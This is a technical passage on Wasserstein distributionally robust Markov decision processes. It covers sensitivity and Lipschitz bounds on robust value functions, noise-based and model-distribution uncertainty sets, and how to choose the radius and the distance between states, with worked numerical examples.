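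For total variation, the condition always holds. Any two different states are at distance 1, and no two distributions are more than 1 apart, so $L_P\le1$. The range of $V$ is at most the range of the rewards divided by $1-\gamma$, and the gap is at most $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the range of the rewards. This bound requires no smoothness, but in total variation a small displacement counts as much as a large one.

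### Explicit bounds when the centre is wrong

Neufeld and Sester (2025), in *Bounding the Difference Between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision Problems*, compare $U$ with the optimal value $V_{\text{true}}$ under the true kernel, which lies somewhere in the ball but need not be its centre. They state their bound as a double sum, which simplifies to

$$0\ \le\ V_{\text{true}}(s)-U(s)\ \le\ \frac{2\,\delta\,(1+\gamma)\,L_r}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L_P)}.$$

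The factor of 2 comes from the triangle inequality, since two laws in the same ball can be as much as $2\delta$ apart. It disappears if the true kernel is the centre of the ball. Here $L_P$ refers to the true kernel. If rewards are bounded, the estimated kernel at the centre only has to be continuous.

Their formula has $1+\gamma$ where the combined bound above has $\gamma$ because they let the reward depend on the next state as well, so the adversary can reduce the current reward along with future rewards. The relevant function of the next state is the reward plus $\gamma V$, whose Lipschitz constant, by recursion, is $L_r(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma L_P)$. Multiplying this by $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ gives exactly their bound, so the two results use the same estimate. The bound does not depend on the dimension of the state space.

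They illustrate the bound with a game in which a player sees how many of ten coins landed heads and bets on whether the next toss will show more or fewer. The stake is 1, the player may decline to bet, and $\gamma=0.45$. The next toss does not depend on the last one, so $L_P=0$, and with $L_r=1$ the bound is about $2.64\,\delta$. The general estimate allows the value function to change by up to 1 per additional head, but its steepest step, between four heads and five, is 0.45. Using this number lowers the bound to about $2.19\,\delta$.

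Zhou, Song and Yüksel (2024), in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity*, prove the bound for a single wrong kernel and credit earlier work with the same result. They also state a sharper form that replaces $\delta\,\mathrm{Lip}(V)$ with the largest error in the expected next value of $V$. They prefer this form for statistical estimates because a learned model may be far from the true one in $W_1$ and still predict this expectation well. For the long-run average reward per step, the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ disappears. Under additional conditions, the optimal averages of two models differ by at most $\delta$ times the Lipschitz constant of the relative value function, which measures how much better it is to start in one state than in another.

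In continuous time, the condition $\gamma L_P<1$ becomes $b>L_F$, where a reward after time $t$ has weight $e^{-bt}$ and neighbouring paths separate no faster than $e^{L_Ft}$. $V$ then has Lipschitz constant at most $L_r/(b-L_F)$. Under this condition, *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (Gim, Yang and Kim, 2026) proves that when the radius and centre of the ball both change, the robust value changes by at most a constant times the sum of the change in radius and the Wasserstein distance between the centres. This covers the practical case in which new data both move the estimate and shrink the radius.

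### A smooth system with an infinitely steep value function

Wang and Blanchet use a one-dimensional example to show that Lipschitz rewards and dynamics do not guarantee a Lipschitz value function. The state $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and the only action doubles it, up to a maximum of 1, so $f(x)=\min(2x,1)$. The discount factor is $\gamma=1/\sqrt2\approx0.707$, and the reward is zero for $x\le1/2$ and $\sqrt x-1/\sqrt2$ above that. The reward has a Lipschitz constant of about 0.71, and the dynamics have $L_P=2$. Since $\gamma L_P\approx1.41$, the geometric series diverges.

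The value function is $V(x)=\sqrt x$. For $x\le1/2$ the Bellman equation is $\sqrt x=\gamma\sqrt{2x}$, which holds because $\gamma\sqrt2=1$, and above $1/2$ the reward makes up the difference. A process that starts at $2^{-k}$ takes $k$ steps to reach 1, where the remaining rewards are worth 1, so its value is $\gamma^k=2^{-k/2}$. A process that starts at 0 stays there and earns nothing. The slope of $\sqrt x$ at 0 is infinite, so the simple penalty is useless at every radius.

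Suppose we add a $W_1$ ball of radius $\delta\le1/2$. If $x\le\delta/2$, the nominal next state $2x$ is within $\delta$ of 0, so the adversary can move it to 0, and the process never earns any reward. Hence $U(x)=0$ for all $x$ up to $\delta/2$, which removes the infinite slope at 0.

Repeated moves extend the flat part to $\delta$. From $x<\delta$, the adversary can move the state to $2x-\delta$, doubling its distance from $\delta$ with each step until the state hits 0. From $x=\delta$, it can hold the state there forever. Above $\delta$, the nominal drift is stronger than the adversary, and $U$ becomes positive.

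The slope just above $\delta$ is steep but finite. The adversary can send a share $\delta/(2x-\delta)$ of the probability from $2x$ down to $\delta$, where it is worth nothing. The rest is worth at most $V(2x)$, so for $\delta<x\le1/2$

$$U(x)\ \le\ \gamma\,\frac{2(x-\delta)}{2x-\delta}\,\sqrt{2x}\ =\ \frac{2(x-\delta)\sqrt x}{2x-\delta}.$$

The average slope between $\delta$ and $x$ is therefore at most $2/\sqrt\delta$. At $\delta=0.01$ that is 20.

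### Every positive radius gives a Lipschitz robust value

Wang and Blanchet prove that this happens in general. Suppose rewards are non-negative and no nominal value exceeds $M$. If the reward is $L_r$-Lipschitz in the current state and the nominal kernel has constant $L_P$ in the distance $W_p$, then for every $\delta>0$

$$\mathrm{Lip}(U)\ \le\ L_r+p\,2^{p-1}\,\frac{L_P\,M}{\delta}.$$

The theorem does not require $\gamma L_P<1$. Its proof compares the worst-case expectations from two nearby states in two steps.

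The first step uses the triangle inequality. The nominal laws from $x$ and $x'$ are at most $L_P\,d(x,x')$ apart, so the ball of radius $\delta$ around one lies inside the ball of radius $\delta+L_P\,d(x,x')$ around the other. Apart from the change in the current reward, moving from $x$ to $x'$ therefore lowers the worst case by no more than increasing the radius at $x$ by $L_P\,d(x,x')$ would.

The second step bounds the effect of the larger radius. For a non-negative function $h$ with nominal expectation $H$, raising the radius from $\delta$ to $\delta+\eta$ lowers the worst-case expectation by at most

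$$p\,2^{p-1}\,H\,\frac{\eta}{\delta}.$$

For $p=1$, this holds because the worst case is a convex function of the radius that starts at $H$ and never goes below zero. It therefore cannot fall faster than $H/\delta$ once the radius reaches $\delta$. For general $p$, the proof bounds the multiplier in the inf-convolution dual by $H/\delta^p$, which limits how fast the worst case changes with the radius.

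The resulting bound on the Lipschitz constant after one robust backup depends on the size of the function being backed up, but not on that function's Lipschitz constant. Robust value iteration from zero therefore stays within the same Lipschitz bound at every step, and so does its limit. The ordinary backup instead carries over $\gamma L_P$ times the old constant, which compounds over repeated backups if $\gamma L_P$ exceeds 1.

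On unbounded spaces, values may grow without limit, and the theorem uses a weight $\kappa(x)\ge1$ such as $1+d(x,x_0)^2$ for a reference state $x_0$. The expected nominal reward may be at most $R\,\kappa(x)$, and one nominal step may multiply $\kappa$ by at most $D$ on average, with $\gamma D<1$. Then

$$|U(x)-U(y)|\ \le\ C\,\big(\kappa(x)+\kappa(y)\big)\,d(x,y),\qquad C=L_r+p\,2^{p-1}\,\frac{L_P}{\delta}\cdot\frac{R}{1-\gamma D}.$$

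Here $L_r$ is the Lipschitz constant of the reward in the same weighted sense. The robust value may get steeper far from $x_0$, but it is Lipschitz on every bounded region. The condition $\gamma D<1$ restricts how fast the process may diverge to infinity, not how fast neighbouring paths separate.

The theorem also covers value functions much rougher than the square root. Harder and Peitz (2024), in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*, recall a system with reward $r(x)=x$ and dynamics $f(x)=4x(1-x)$ on the unit interval, whose value function has no derivative anywhere if $\gamma\ge1/2$. The gradient penalty from the small-radius expansion is therefore undefined for this value function. Yet for every positive radius, the robust value function is Lipschitz and so differentiable at almost every point.

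A function with a finite Lipschitz constant is easier to approximate on a grid. With grid spacing $h$, the error for such a function is at most proportional to $h$, but the error for $\sqrt x$, which is not Lipschitz near 0, is of order $\sqrt h$ there.

### Why the effect depends on the distance

Wang and Blanchet point out that a Kullback-Leibler ball does not smooth the value function in this example. The doubling system is deterministic, so the ball contains only the nominal law, and the value function remains $\sqrt x$ at every radius.

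Total variation balls smooth the value function, but too little. The adversary can move a share $\delta$ of the probability to 0 from any distance, so $U(x)=\gamma(1-\delta)\,U(2x)$ for $x\le1/2$. Near 0, this has the same effect as reducing the discount factor to $\gamma(1-\delta)$. At $\delta=0.1$, $U$ behaves like $x^{0.65}$ near 0, so its slope there is still infinite. The slope becomes finite only when $\delta$ reaches about 0.29.

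The difference comes from the first step of the proof, which needs the nominal laws from neighbouring states to be close in the distance that defines the ball. Two point masses at slightly different positions are close in $W_1$, but their total variation distance is 1 and their Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite. A kernel with enough random noise can be Lipschitz in total variation, but then the nominal value function is already Lipschitz, because expected next values from two states differ by at most the range of $V$ times the total variation distance between the two laws.

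Harder and Peitz show that adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the state at every step makes the value function differentiable. In one dimension, their formula for the gradient implies a slope of at most about $L_r+0.8\,\gamma M/\sigma$, where $M$ bounds the values. The noise level appears in the denominator, as the radius does in Wang and Blanchet's theorem.

The adversary may perturb the law of the noise that drives the system rather than the law of the next state. Wang and Blanchet obtain a bound of the same order, $1/\delta$, whether or not this adversary sees the current action. They assume that the noise can compensate for a change of state, meaning that for any two states $x$ and $y$ and any allowed noise law, some other noise law within $L_P\,d(x,y)$ of it produces the same next-state law from $y$ as the first does from $x$. Additive noise that can take any value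 satisfies this if the rest of the dynamics are Lipschitz, since a shift in the noise cancels the effect of the difference between the states.

The condition can fail when the noise is multiplicative, as in the modified doubling system $f(x,w)=\min(2xw,1)$ with nominal noise $w=1$. At $x=0$ the noise has no effect, so changing its distribution cannot reproduce the effect of starting from another state. For small $x$, the most damaging choice is to set $w=0$ with probability $\delta$. With $\delta=0.1$, the robust value again behaves like $x^{0.65}$ near 0.

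Another of their theorems allows the two next-state laws to differ by up to $L^*$ times the distance between the states, provided that $\gamma L^*<1$. The Lipschitz bound then grows by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma L^*)$. If the noise cannot compensate for any of the expansion in the dynamics, $L^*$ is the full expansion rate, and the requirement matches the condition $\gamma L_P<1$ for nominal values.

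### A smooth robust value can still be far from the nominal one

It is tempting to insert the Lipschitz constant of $U$ into the sensitivity bound. This is legitimate. The nominal backup of $U$ exceeds the robust one by at most $\gamma\delta\,\mathrm{Lip}(U)$, and the discounted total of these differences gives

$$V(s)-U(s)\ \le\ \frac{\gamma\,\delta\,\mathrm{Lip}(U)}{1-\gamma}.$$

But the theorem bounds $\mathrm{Lip}(U)$ only by a constant of order $1/\delta$, so the radius cancels on the right-hand side. In the doubling example, that side is about 4.8 however small $\delta$ is, although no value exceeds 1. The theorem shows that $U$ is smooth at each fixed radius, but not that $U$ approaches $V$ as the radius shrinks.

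A direct argument from the continuity of $V$ does. Let $\omega$ be a concave increasing function with $|V(x)-V(y)|\le\omega(d(x,y))$, which makes it an upper bound on the modulus of continuity of $V$. A plan that moves probability by $\delta$ on average lowers the expectation by at most the average of $\omega$ over the distances moved. Because $\omega$ is concave, that average is at most $\omega(\delta)$. The adversary can therefore take at most $\gamma\,\omega(\delta)$ at each step, and the discounted total gives

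$$0\ \le\ V(s)-U(s)\ \le\ \frac{\gamma\,\omega(\delta)}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $V$ is Hölder continuous with exponent $\alpha$, meaning that $\omega(t)=A\,t^\alpha$ for some constant $A$, the gap is of order $\delta^\alpha$. For $V(x)=\sqrt x$ we can take $A=1$ and $\alpha=1/2$, so the gap is at most $2.41\sqrt\delta$. At $x=\delta$ the gap equals $\sqrt\delta$, because $V=\sqrt\delta$ and $U=0$ there, so no bound proportional to $\delta$ could hold in this example. With a radius of $\delta=0.01$, the bound $2.41\sqrt\delta$ is 0.24 and the gap at $x=\delta$ is 0.1.

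Harder and Peitz supply the exponent for systems on a bounded space with a Lipschitz reward. They study a fixed policy under which the expected distance between neighbouring paths grows by a factor of at most $L$ per step. If $\gamma L>1$, the value function is Hölder continuous with exponent

$$\alpha=\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{\ln L}.$$

Their proof bounds the distance between two paths after $n$ steps by $L^n$ times the initial distance until that bound reaches the diameter of the space, and by the diameter after that. The same argument applies to the optimal value function with $L=L_P$, since taking a maximum over actions cannot increase the modulus. At the boundary $\gamma L=1$, the modulus is of order $t\ln(1/t)$, only slightly worse than Lipschitz. In the doubling example, the formula correctly gives $\alpha=1/2$.

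This bound fills the empty row of the table. For $\gamma=0.9$, $L_P=1.2$, $L_r=1$ and a space of diameter 1, the exponent is 0.58. The bound on the gap is about 13.7 at $\delta=0.01$, which is uninformative if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and about 1.0 at $\delta=0.0001$. More unstable systems need far smaller radii. At $L_P=2$ the exponent is only 0.15, so dividing the radius by 100 only roughly halves the bound.

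## Choosing what is perturbed, the function class and the radius

The term "Wasserstein robust MDP" is used for three different constructions. In the one used so far, the ball contains distributions of the next state for a given state and action. In the second, the ball is around the distribution of the random noise that drives the system, and in the third, it is around a probability distribution over whole transition models. Each construction leads to a penalty equal to the radius times the Lipschitz constant of a different function.

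| Ball around | Function whose Lipschitz constant enters the penalty | What the modeller needs |
|---|---|---|
| the law of the next state | $V(s')$, as a function of the next state $s'$ | a nominal law for every state and action |
| the law of the noise | $V(f(s,a,w))$, as a function of the noise $w$ | known dynamics $f$ and samples of the noise |
| a distribution over models | the value of a policy, as a function of the model | a sample of transition models |

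### A ball around the noise

Many control problems have dynamics of the form $s'=f(s,a,w)$, where $f$ is a known function and $w$ is random noise with nominal law $\psi_0$. Yang draws a Wasserstein ball around the empirical law of past noise values. For a fixed state and action, $V(f(s,a,w))$ is an ordinary function of $w$, so the duality results apply to it directly. The simple bound for a $W_1$ ball becomes

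$$\inf_{W_1(\psi,\psi_0)\le\delta}\mathbb E_\psi V(f(s,a,w))\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{\psi_0}V(f(s,a,w))-\delta\,\mathrm{Lip}_w\big(V(f(s,a,\cdot))\big).$$

The Lipschitz constant in this bound is at most $\mathrm{Lip}(V)$ times the gain of $f$, which is the largest ratio of a change in the next state to the change in noise that causes it.

If the noise is additive, with $s'=g(s,a)+w$ on the whole of $\mathbb R^d$, the gain is 1 and shifting the noise ball by $g(s,a)$ gives the next-state ball. In general the two sets of next-state laws differ, and Wang and Blanchet point out that those produced by a noise ball usually do not form a ball in any distance.

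Suppose an investor with wealth $x$ puts an amount $a$ into a stock and keeps the rest in cash. If each dollar in the stock grows to $w$, the next wealth is $x-a+aw$, so the gain from $w$ to next wealth is $a$. The penalty from a noise ball around the distribution of $w$ therefore grows with the amount at risk, and it can change the policy even if the radius is the same everywhere. A next-state penalty with one radius everywhere is the same for cash and stock, so it leaves the nominal policy optimal.

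This assumes that $f$ is exactly right. An investor who holds only cash gets no protection, even if the bank might fail. Likewise, a noise ball does not protect a robot against an error in its simulated mass unless the mass enters the dynamics through $w$. Romao and colleagues consider noise balls reasonable when the uncertainty is a parameter or an additive disturbance in known dynamics. They argue that for a general transition kernel, the ball has to vary with the state and action.

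Wang, Si and colleagues (2024) point out in *Statistical Learning of Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces* that known dynamics also allow better use of the data, because every observed noise value is informative about all states and actions. Suppose a log contains 10,000 transitions spread evenly over 1,000 state-action pairs. Each next-state ball is then built from ten samples, while the noise ball is built from all 10,000. However, the robust backup doesn't fully exploit this common noise law, because it lets the adversary pick a different law in each state and at each step. Yang concedes that this gives the adversary more freedom than it needs.

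### Whether the adversary sees the action

Yang's adversary sees the current action before it chooses the noise law. Wang and colleagues compare this action-aware adversary with an unaware one, which must choose the noise law without seeing the action. The two backups are

$$\text{aware:}\quad \sup_a\inf_\psi\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_\psi V(f(s,a,w))\Big],$$

$$\text{unaware:}\quad \sup_\pi\inf_\psi\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_\psi V(f(s,a,w))\Big].$$

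The unaware backup is never lower, because the decision maker can still play a single action with certainty. The unaware backup is a state-rectangular problem, and its best policy may have to be randomised.

Suppose a ship can take a northern or a southern route. A current $w$, which averages zero under the nominal law, makes the next value $10+w$ on the northern route and $10-w$ on the southern one. With a $W_1$ radius of 1, the adversary can shift the average current by up to 1 in either direction. If the adversary sees the route before choosing the shift, it can lower the expected value to 9 on either route. If it doesn't, choosing the route by a fair coin toss guarantees an expected value of 10, because the current's effects on the two routes cancel.

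Against an aware adversary, the bound deducts the radius times the average of the actions' Lipschitz constants in $w$, which is 1 in this example, whereas against an unaware adversary it deducts the radius times the Lipschitz constant of the averaged function, which is 0. In the state-rectangular $L_p$ sets considered earlier, the adversary had to split a budget among the actions. Here a single noise law affects every action at full strength, so randomising helps only if the actions respond to the noise differently.

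*On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examines how the adversary's information and the type of rectangularity affect the robust Bellman equation, and treats convex and non-convex state-rectangular sets separately. Wasserstein balls are convex, so an unaware noise adversary falls under the convex case, which is better behaved.

The choice between the two adversaries should depend on the application. Wang and colleagues recommend the aware adversary for portfolios, since a large trade can move the market. For a workshop that makes goods to order, they recommend the unaware one, because customers do not time their orders by how fast the workshop is running. They warn that an aware adversary would make the workshop's policy too conservative, but add that learning and optimisation can be harder when the adversary is unaware.

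The size of this effect depends on whether the worst law differs between actions. In the workshop, the next job waits for $\max(x+1/a-w,\,0)$, where $x$ is the present job's wait, $a$ the service rate and $w$ the gap between arrivals. Suppose the present job did not wait, gaps of 0.5 and 1 hour are equally likely, the service rate can be set so that a job takes either 0.5 or 1 hour, and value falls in proportion to the wait. For radii up to 0.25, shortening the half-hour gaps does the most damage at both speeds. The same law is therefore worst for both actions, and the adversary gains nothing by seeing the action.

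### A ball around a distribution over models

*Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, by Derman and Mannor, starts from $n$ recorded episodes. They estimate a transition model $\hat P_i$ from each episode by counting transitions, and the centre of their ball gives each estimate probability $1/n$. The adversary chooses a distribution $\mu$ over models within Wasserstein distance $\delta$ of this centre, where a norm measures the distance between two models. Their main theorem bounds the worst-case average value of a fixed policy $\pi$:

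$$\inf_\mu\ \mathbb E_{P\sim\mu}V^\pi_P(s)\ \ge\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nV^\pi_{\hat P_i}(s)-L\,\delta,\qquad L=\frac{\beta\,\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$V^\pi_P$ is the value of the policy under model $P$, $R_{\max}$ bounds the absolute reward, and $\beta$ converts the chosen norm into differences between probabilities.

The constant $L$ bounds how fast the value of a policy can change with the model. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the range of the value function, and the other from repeating the same model error at every step, as in the total variation bound of the previous section. The theorem follows from Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, applied to the value as a function of the model. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $R_{\max}=\beta=1$, $L$ is 90 and values lie between $-10$ and 10, so the bound is uninformative for radii above about 0.22. At $\gamma=0.99$, it is uninformative for radii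 above about 0.02.

In Derman and Mannor's theorem, the constant is at most $L$ and may depend on the policy and the state. But their proof extends the value function beyond the valid models by giving it slope $L$ in every direction, which makes the constant equal to $L$ for every policy and state. The penalty therefore lowers the value of every policy by the same amount and does not change the decision, as with a uniform radius in the penalised backup.

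They also give a finite-sample guarantee. With probability at least $1-\eta$, the robust policy's average value under the true distribution over models is no lower than its computed worst case, provided that the radius at each state $s$ is of order

$$\Big(\frac{\log(1/\eta)}{n_s}\Big)^{1/m},\qquad m=|\mathcal S|\,|\mathcal A|.$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of transitions recorded from $s$, and $m$ is the number of states times the number of actions, with $m \geq 3$. With ten states and three actions, $m=30$, so shrinking the radius tenfold requires $10^{30}$ times as much data. With too little data, the ball contains every distribution over models, and the problem becomes an ordinary robust MDP over the full uncertainty set.

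If models vary between episodes, it is safer to take the sample size in the guarantee as the number of episodes than as their total length. Otherwise, one very long episode would shrink the radius almost to zero, even though it provides only one draw from the distribution over models. Even when episodes are counted, each $\hat P_i$ is a noisy estimate, and more episodes of the same length do not remove that noise.

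### When a distribution over models reduces to its mean

In his notes of November 2026, Grand-Clément shows that many problems of this kind are equivalent to ordinary robust MDPs. He assumes that the distribution over models is independent across states, that nature draws a new model at every step, and that the decision maker never sees the draws. Drawing a model and then a next state from it gives the same probabilities as drawing the next state from the average model, so by induction over time, the return depends on the distribution over models only through its mean.

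The adversary therefore only has to choose a mean. If the set of possible means is convex and compact, the problem is equivalent to a state-rectangular robust MDP over that set, and a stationary policy is optimal from every starting state. It makes no difference whether the adversary keeps one distribution throughout or changes it at every step.

For a Wasserstein ball of radius $\delta$ around $N$ equally likely models $\bar P_i$, Grand-Clément gives the set of means explicitly. In state $s$ it consists of all averages $\frac1N\sum_iP_i(s)$ for which

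$$\frac1N\sum_i\|P_i(s)-\bar P_i(s)\|^p\le\delta^p.$$

By the triangle inequality and Jensen's inequality, each such average lies within $\delta$ of the average of the $\bar P_i(s)$. Conversely, the adversary can reach any point within $\delta$ of that average by shifting all $N$ models equally, as long as the shifted probabilities stay non-negative. So for small radii and positive probabilities, the set is a norm ball around the average model for every exponent $p$. With an $L_1$ or $L_2$ norm on the probabilities, this ball does not depend on the distance between states, even though it comes from a Wasserstein ball.

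Derman and Mannor instead average the values $V^\pi_P$, which means nature draws one model and keeps it for the whole trajectory. This can give a very different value from redrawing the model at every step. Suppose a process earns 1 per step in its current state, remains there with probability $q$, and otherwise stops earning forever. Its value is $1/(1-\gamma q)$. Let $\gamma=0.9$, and let $q$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability. If nature draws $q$ once, the average value is $(1+10)/2=5.5$. If it redraws $q$ at every step, the process behaves as if $q$ were 0.5, and the value is about 1.8.

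Drawing the model once per trajectory suits a fleet of robots in which each machine has its own friction, while redrawing it at every step suits disturbances that are new each time. When the model is drawn once, a policy is easy to evaluate by computing its value under each of the $n$ models and averaging the results. But finding the policy with the best average means solving a multi-model MDP, which Grand-Clément describes as intractable in general, even with only two models.

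### Covering the true law

One way to set the radius is to make the uncertainty set contain the true kernel with, say, 95% probability, so that the robust value is a lower bound with at least that probability. For next-state balls, each ball must contain its own true law. With 1,000 state-action pairs, the simplest way to ensure this is to let each ball fail with probability at most 0.00005. A noise ball has to contain only one true law, that of the noise. Yang uses the contraction property to show that the single-stage guarantee then extends to the infinite horizon with no loss of confidence.

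A ball with a badly placed centre needs a larger radius to contain the true law. *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* gives an example in which 20% of the data are outliers. The centre of a standard Bayesian set was at a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.38 from the true law but only 0.18 from a wrong law with too high a mean, so any ball large enough to contain the true law also contained the wrong one. When the centre was an estimate that resists outliers and the distance was maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the true law was at 0.55 and the wrong one at 0.65, so a ball of radius 0.6 would contain the true law and exclude the wrong one.

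Even with a correctly specified centre, a Wasserstein radius shrinks slowly in high dimensions. Take $n$ samples from the uniform law on a $d$-dimensional unit cube. Balls of radius $t$ around the samples have total volume at most a constant times $n\,t^d$, so they cover less than half of the cube when $t$ is a small multiple of $n^{-1/d}$. Any transport plan from the true law to the samples must then move at least half of the probability farther than $t$, so the $W_1$ distance is at least $t/2$.

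For $d\ge3$ this lower bound has the right order. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) shows that the $W_1$ distance between the samples and a $d$-dimensional law shrinks at a rate of exactly $n^{-1/d}$. Here $d$ is the dimension of the law itself, so it may be less than ten for a robot with ten coordinates if the robot's next state varies in only a few directions. To set a radius with a given confidence, a modeller also needs bounds on the probability of a large deviation. *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) gives these bounds, and the exponent $1/m$ in Derman and Mannor's theorem comes from the same work. The constants also matter, and *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* (Fournier, 2022) derives explicit ones because those implied by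 earlier proofs were rather large.

MMD does not have this problem. The mean embedding of the samples is an average of $n$ independent bumps, so its expected squared error is a variance divided by $n$:

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{MMD}(\hat P_n,P)^2\big]=\frac{\mathbb E\,k(X,X)-\mathbb E\,k(X,X')}{n}.$$

Here $\hat P_n$ is the law that puts probability $1/n$ on each sample, and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the true law $P$. If the kernel never exceeds 1, the right-hand side is at most $1/n$ in every dimension, and the typical distance is at most $n^{-1/2}$. Romao and colleagues cite the same rate for their MMD balls around an empirical law.

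In dimension 10, a tenfold smaller $W_1$ radius therefore requires $10^{10}$ times as much data, while a tenfold smaller MMD radius requires 100 times as much. A dataset of 1,000 samples would have to grow to ten trillion for $W_1$ and to 100,000 for MMD.

However, the smaller radius may come with a larger gauge, since a kink in $V$ can make its kernel norm very large or infinite. In high dimensions, a bounded kernel norm is usually a much stronger smoothness condition than a bounded Lipschitz constant.

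### A fixed radius

A modeller can also choose the radius by judgement, to allow for how far conditions after deployment may differ from those in the data. The data then determine only the centre. For a noise ball of fixed radius, Wang and colleagues prove that the largest error over all states in the estimated robust value falls at the rate $n^{-1/2}$, whatever the dimension of the noise, and that no method achieves a faster rate in general.

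The rate does not depend on the dimension because, by the inf-convolution dual, the worst case depends on the noise law only through the average of an inf-convolution. A program therefore needs to estimate one average for each state, action and multiplier $\lambda$, rather than the whole law in $W_1$. Wang and colleagues bound the errors in all these averages at once, but their bound has a term proportional to $1/\delta$, so it gets worse as the radius shrinks. They assume that $V(f(s,a,w))$ is Lipschitz in the state and action, and the smoothness theorem for noise balls gives conditions under which it is Lipschitz in the state. For an unaware adversary, they prove the rate for finitely many actions and leave open whether it holds for a continuum.

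Learning is harder with some other uncertainty sets, such as balls in a $\phi$-divergence where $\phi(t)$ grows like $t^k$ with $k<2$. The best rate for these balls is slower than $n^{-1/2}$. At $k=3/2$, for example, it is $n^{-1/3}$ up to a logarithmic factor.

Even an accurate estimate of the robust value does not guarantee that the policy will earn that much in the real system. If the true noise distribution lies outside the fixed ball, the policy may earn less, no matter how many samples the modeller has.

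### Test functions that matter to the decision

A Wasserstein ball of sufficient radius contains the true distribution, but a backup uses only the expectation of one function. For a single fixed $V$ with range $B$, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\eta$, the sample average exceeds the true expectation by at most $B\sqrt{\log(1/\eta)/(2n)}$, in any dimension. In practice, the program computes $V$ from the same samples, so $V$ isn't fixed in advance. Suppose the program compares 1,000 policies, and each estimate has a 5% chance of being far too high. About 50 will be far too high, and the program is likely to choose one of those policies. The error bound therefore has to hold for all the candidates at once.

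Fang and colleagues build this requirement into the distance. Their targeted integral probability metric, published in July 2026, uses as test functions the losses $\ell(x,\cdot)$ of all feasible decisions $x$. The uncertainty set contains every law $Q$ with

$$\mathbb E_Q\,\ell(x,\cdot)\ \le\ \mathbb E_{P_0}\,\ell(x,\cdot)+\delta\qquad\text{for every feasible } x,$$

subject to a cap on its second moment. The condition is one-sided because a law that lowers the expected loss does no harm.

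If the losses have light tails and $x$ has $D$ components, a radius of order $\sqrt{D\log n/n}$ is enough for the set to contain the true law with high probability. This rate does not depend on the dimension of the uncertain quantity. The true expected loss of the robust decision is then at most its computed worst case, and it exceeds the lowest achievable loss by an amount of the same order as the radius.

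The guarantee also applies to logs from an MDP, where successive samples depend on one another. For bounded losses and data from a single trajectory of a Markov chain, the radius grows by a factor of $\sqrt{(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)}$, where $\lambda$ measures how slowly the chain's dependence on past states decays. At $\lambda=0.9$ the factor is about 4.4, so the modeller needs roughly 19 times as many samples as with independent data to get the same radius.

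The loss of each feasible decision is a test function, so the adversary can raise any decision's expected loss by at most $\delta$. If it could raise each one by exactly $\delta$, the robust decision would be the one with the lowest average loss in the data. A targeted set therefore changes the decision only where something prevents the adversary from reaching $\delta$, such as the cap on the second moment, the limits of the state space, or the constraints from the other decisions.

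Fang and colleagues study problems with a single decision. In an MDP the relevant test functions are value functions, and the robust value function depends on the uncertainty set that the modeller is trying to design. The modeller can avoid this circularity by finding a class that must contain the robust value function. Müller's class of increasing convex functions for the job seeker is an example, because it contains the value function whatever the distribution of offers.

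### A value function outside the class

If the class does not contain the true value function, the error can go in either direction. Suppose a robot's next state consists of its position and its battery temperature. The value is 10 while the battery is cool and 4 once it overheats, which never happens under the nominal law. If a modeller thinks only position matters and uses a class of functions of position alone, temperature has no effect on the distance between laws. Every ball therefore contains a law under which the battery is certain to overheat, and the exact worst case is 4 at any radius, even if the real risk of overheating is tiny.

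The penalised backup makes the opposite error. A program fits the value as a function of position, using samples in which the battery is always cool, and obtains the constant 10. The gauge of a constant is zero, so the penalty is zero. The program returns a robust value of 10, although a law in its uncertainty set gives 4. More samples from the nominal law would not reveal the mistake.

As before, subtracting a bound $e$ on the fitting error restores a valid lower bound. But a Bellman recursion repeats the subtraction at every step, and the total is $\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$, which is 9.9 when $\gamma=0.99$ and $e=0.1$. A small class is therefore most useful when the modeller can prove that backups stay inside it.

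### The distance between states

For Wasserstein balls, choosing the class of test functions amounts to choosing a distance between states. If a change of units scales all distances equally, as in the three-state example, adjusting the radius restores the original ball. Rescaling only one coordinate changes the ball's shape, so no choice of radius restores it.

Suppose a robot's state consists of its position in metres and its tilt, and value falls by 3 per metre and by 0.1 per degree. The modeller uses Euclidean distance and a $W_1$ radius of 0.05.

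| Unit of tilt | $\mathrm{Lip}(V)$ | Penalty | The adversary's cheapest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| degrees | 3.00 | 0.15 | 5.0 cm and 0.002 degrees |
| radians | 6.47 | 0.32 | 2.3 cm and 2.5 degrees |

The robot and its value function are the same in both rows. In radians, a tilt of one degree counts as a distance of only 0.017, so the adversary can change the tilt much more, and the penalty more than doubles.

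The unit can also change the decision. Suppose the noise ball has the same radius, and one action exposes the robot only to position noise and the other only to tilt noise, each with a gain of 1. The penalty on the first action is 0.15. The penalty on the second is 0.005 if the modeller measures tilt in degrees and 0.29 if in radians. The robust policy will therefore tend to avoid the first action if tilt is in degrees and the second if it is in radians.

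A sensible remedy is to divide each coordinate by the model error that the modeller considers plausible for it. With plausible errors of 2 cm and 1 degree and a radius of 1, the penalty is $\sqrt{(0.02\times3)^2+(1\times0.1)^2}\approx0.12$ in any units. An engineer can then check the modeller's judgement about the model by looking at these scales.

Euclidean distance can also exaggerate differences that do not matter. Fang and colleagues consider a loss that is a sum of two terms, each depending on one coordinate. Two distributions with the same marginals but different dependence between the coordinates can be far apart in Wasserstein distance, yet every decision has the same expected loss under both. Conversely, if one term has a very large weight, a tiny move in its coordinate changes the loss a lot but the distance very little.

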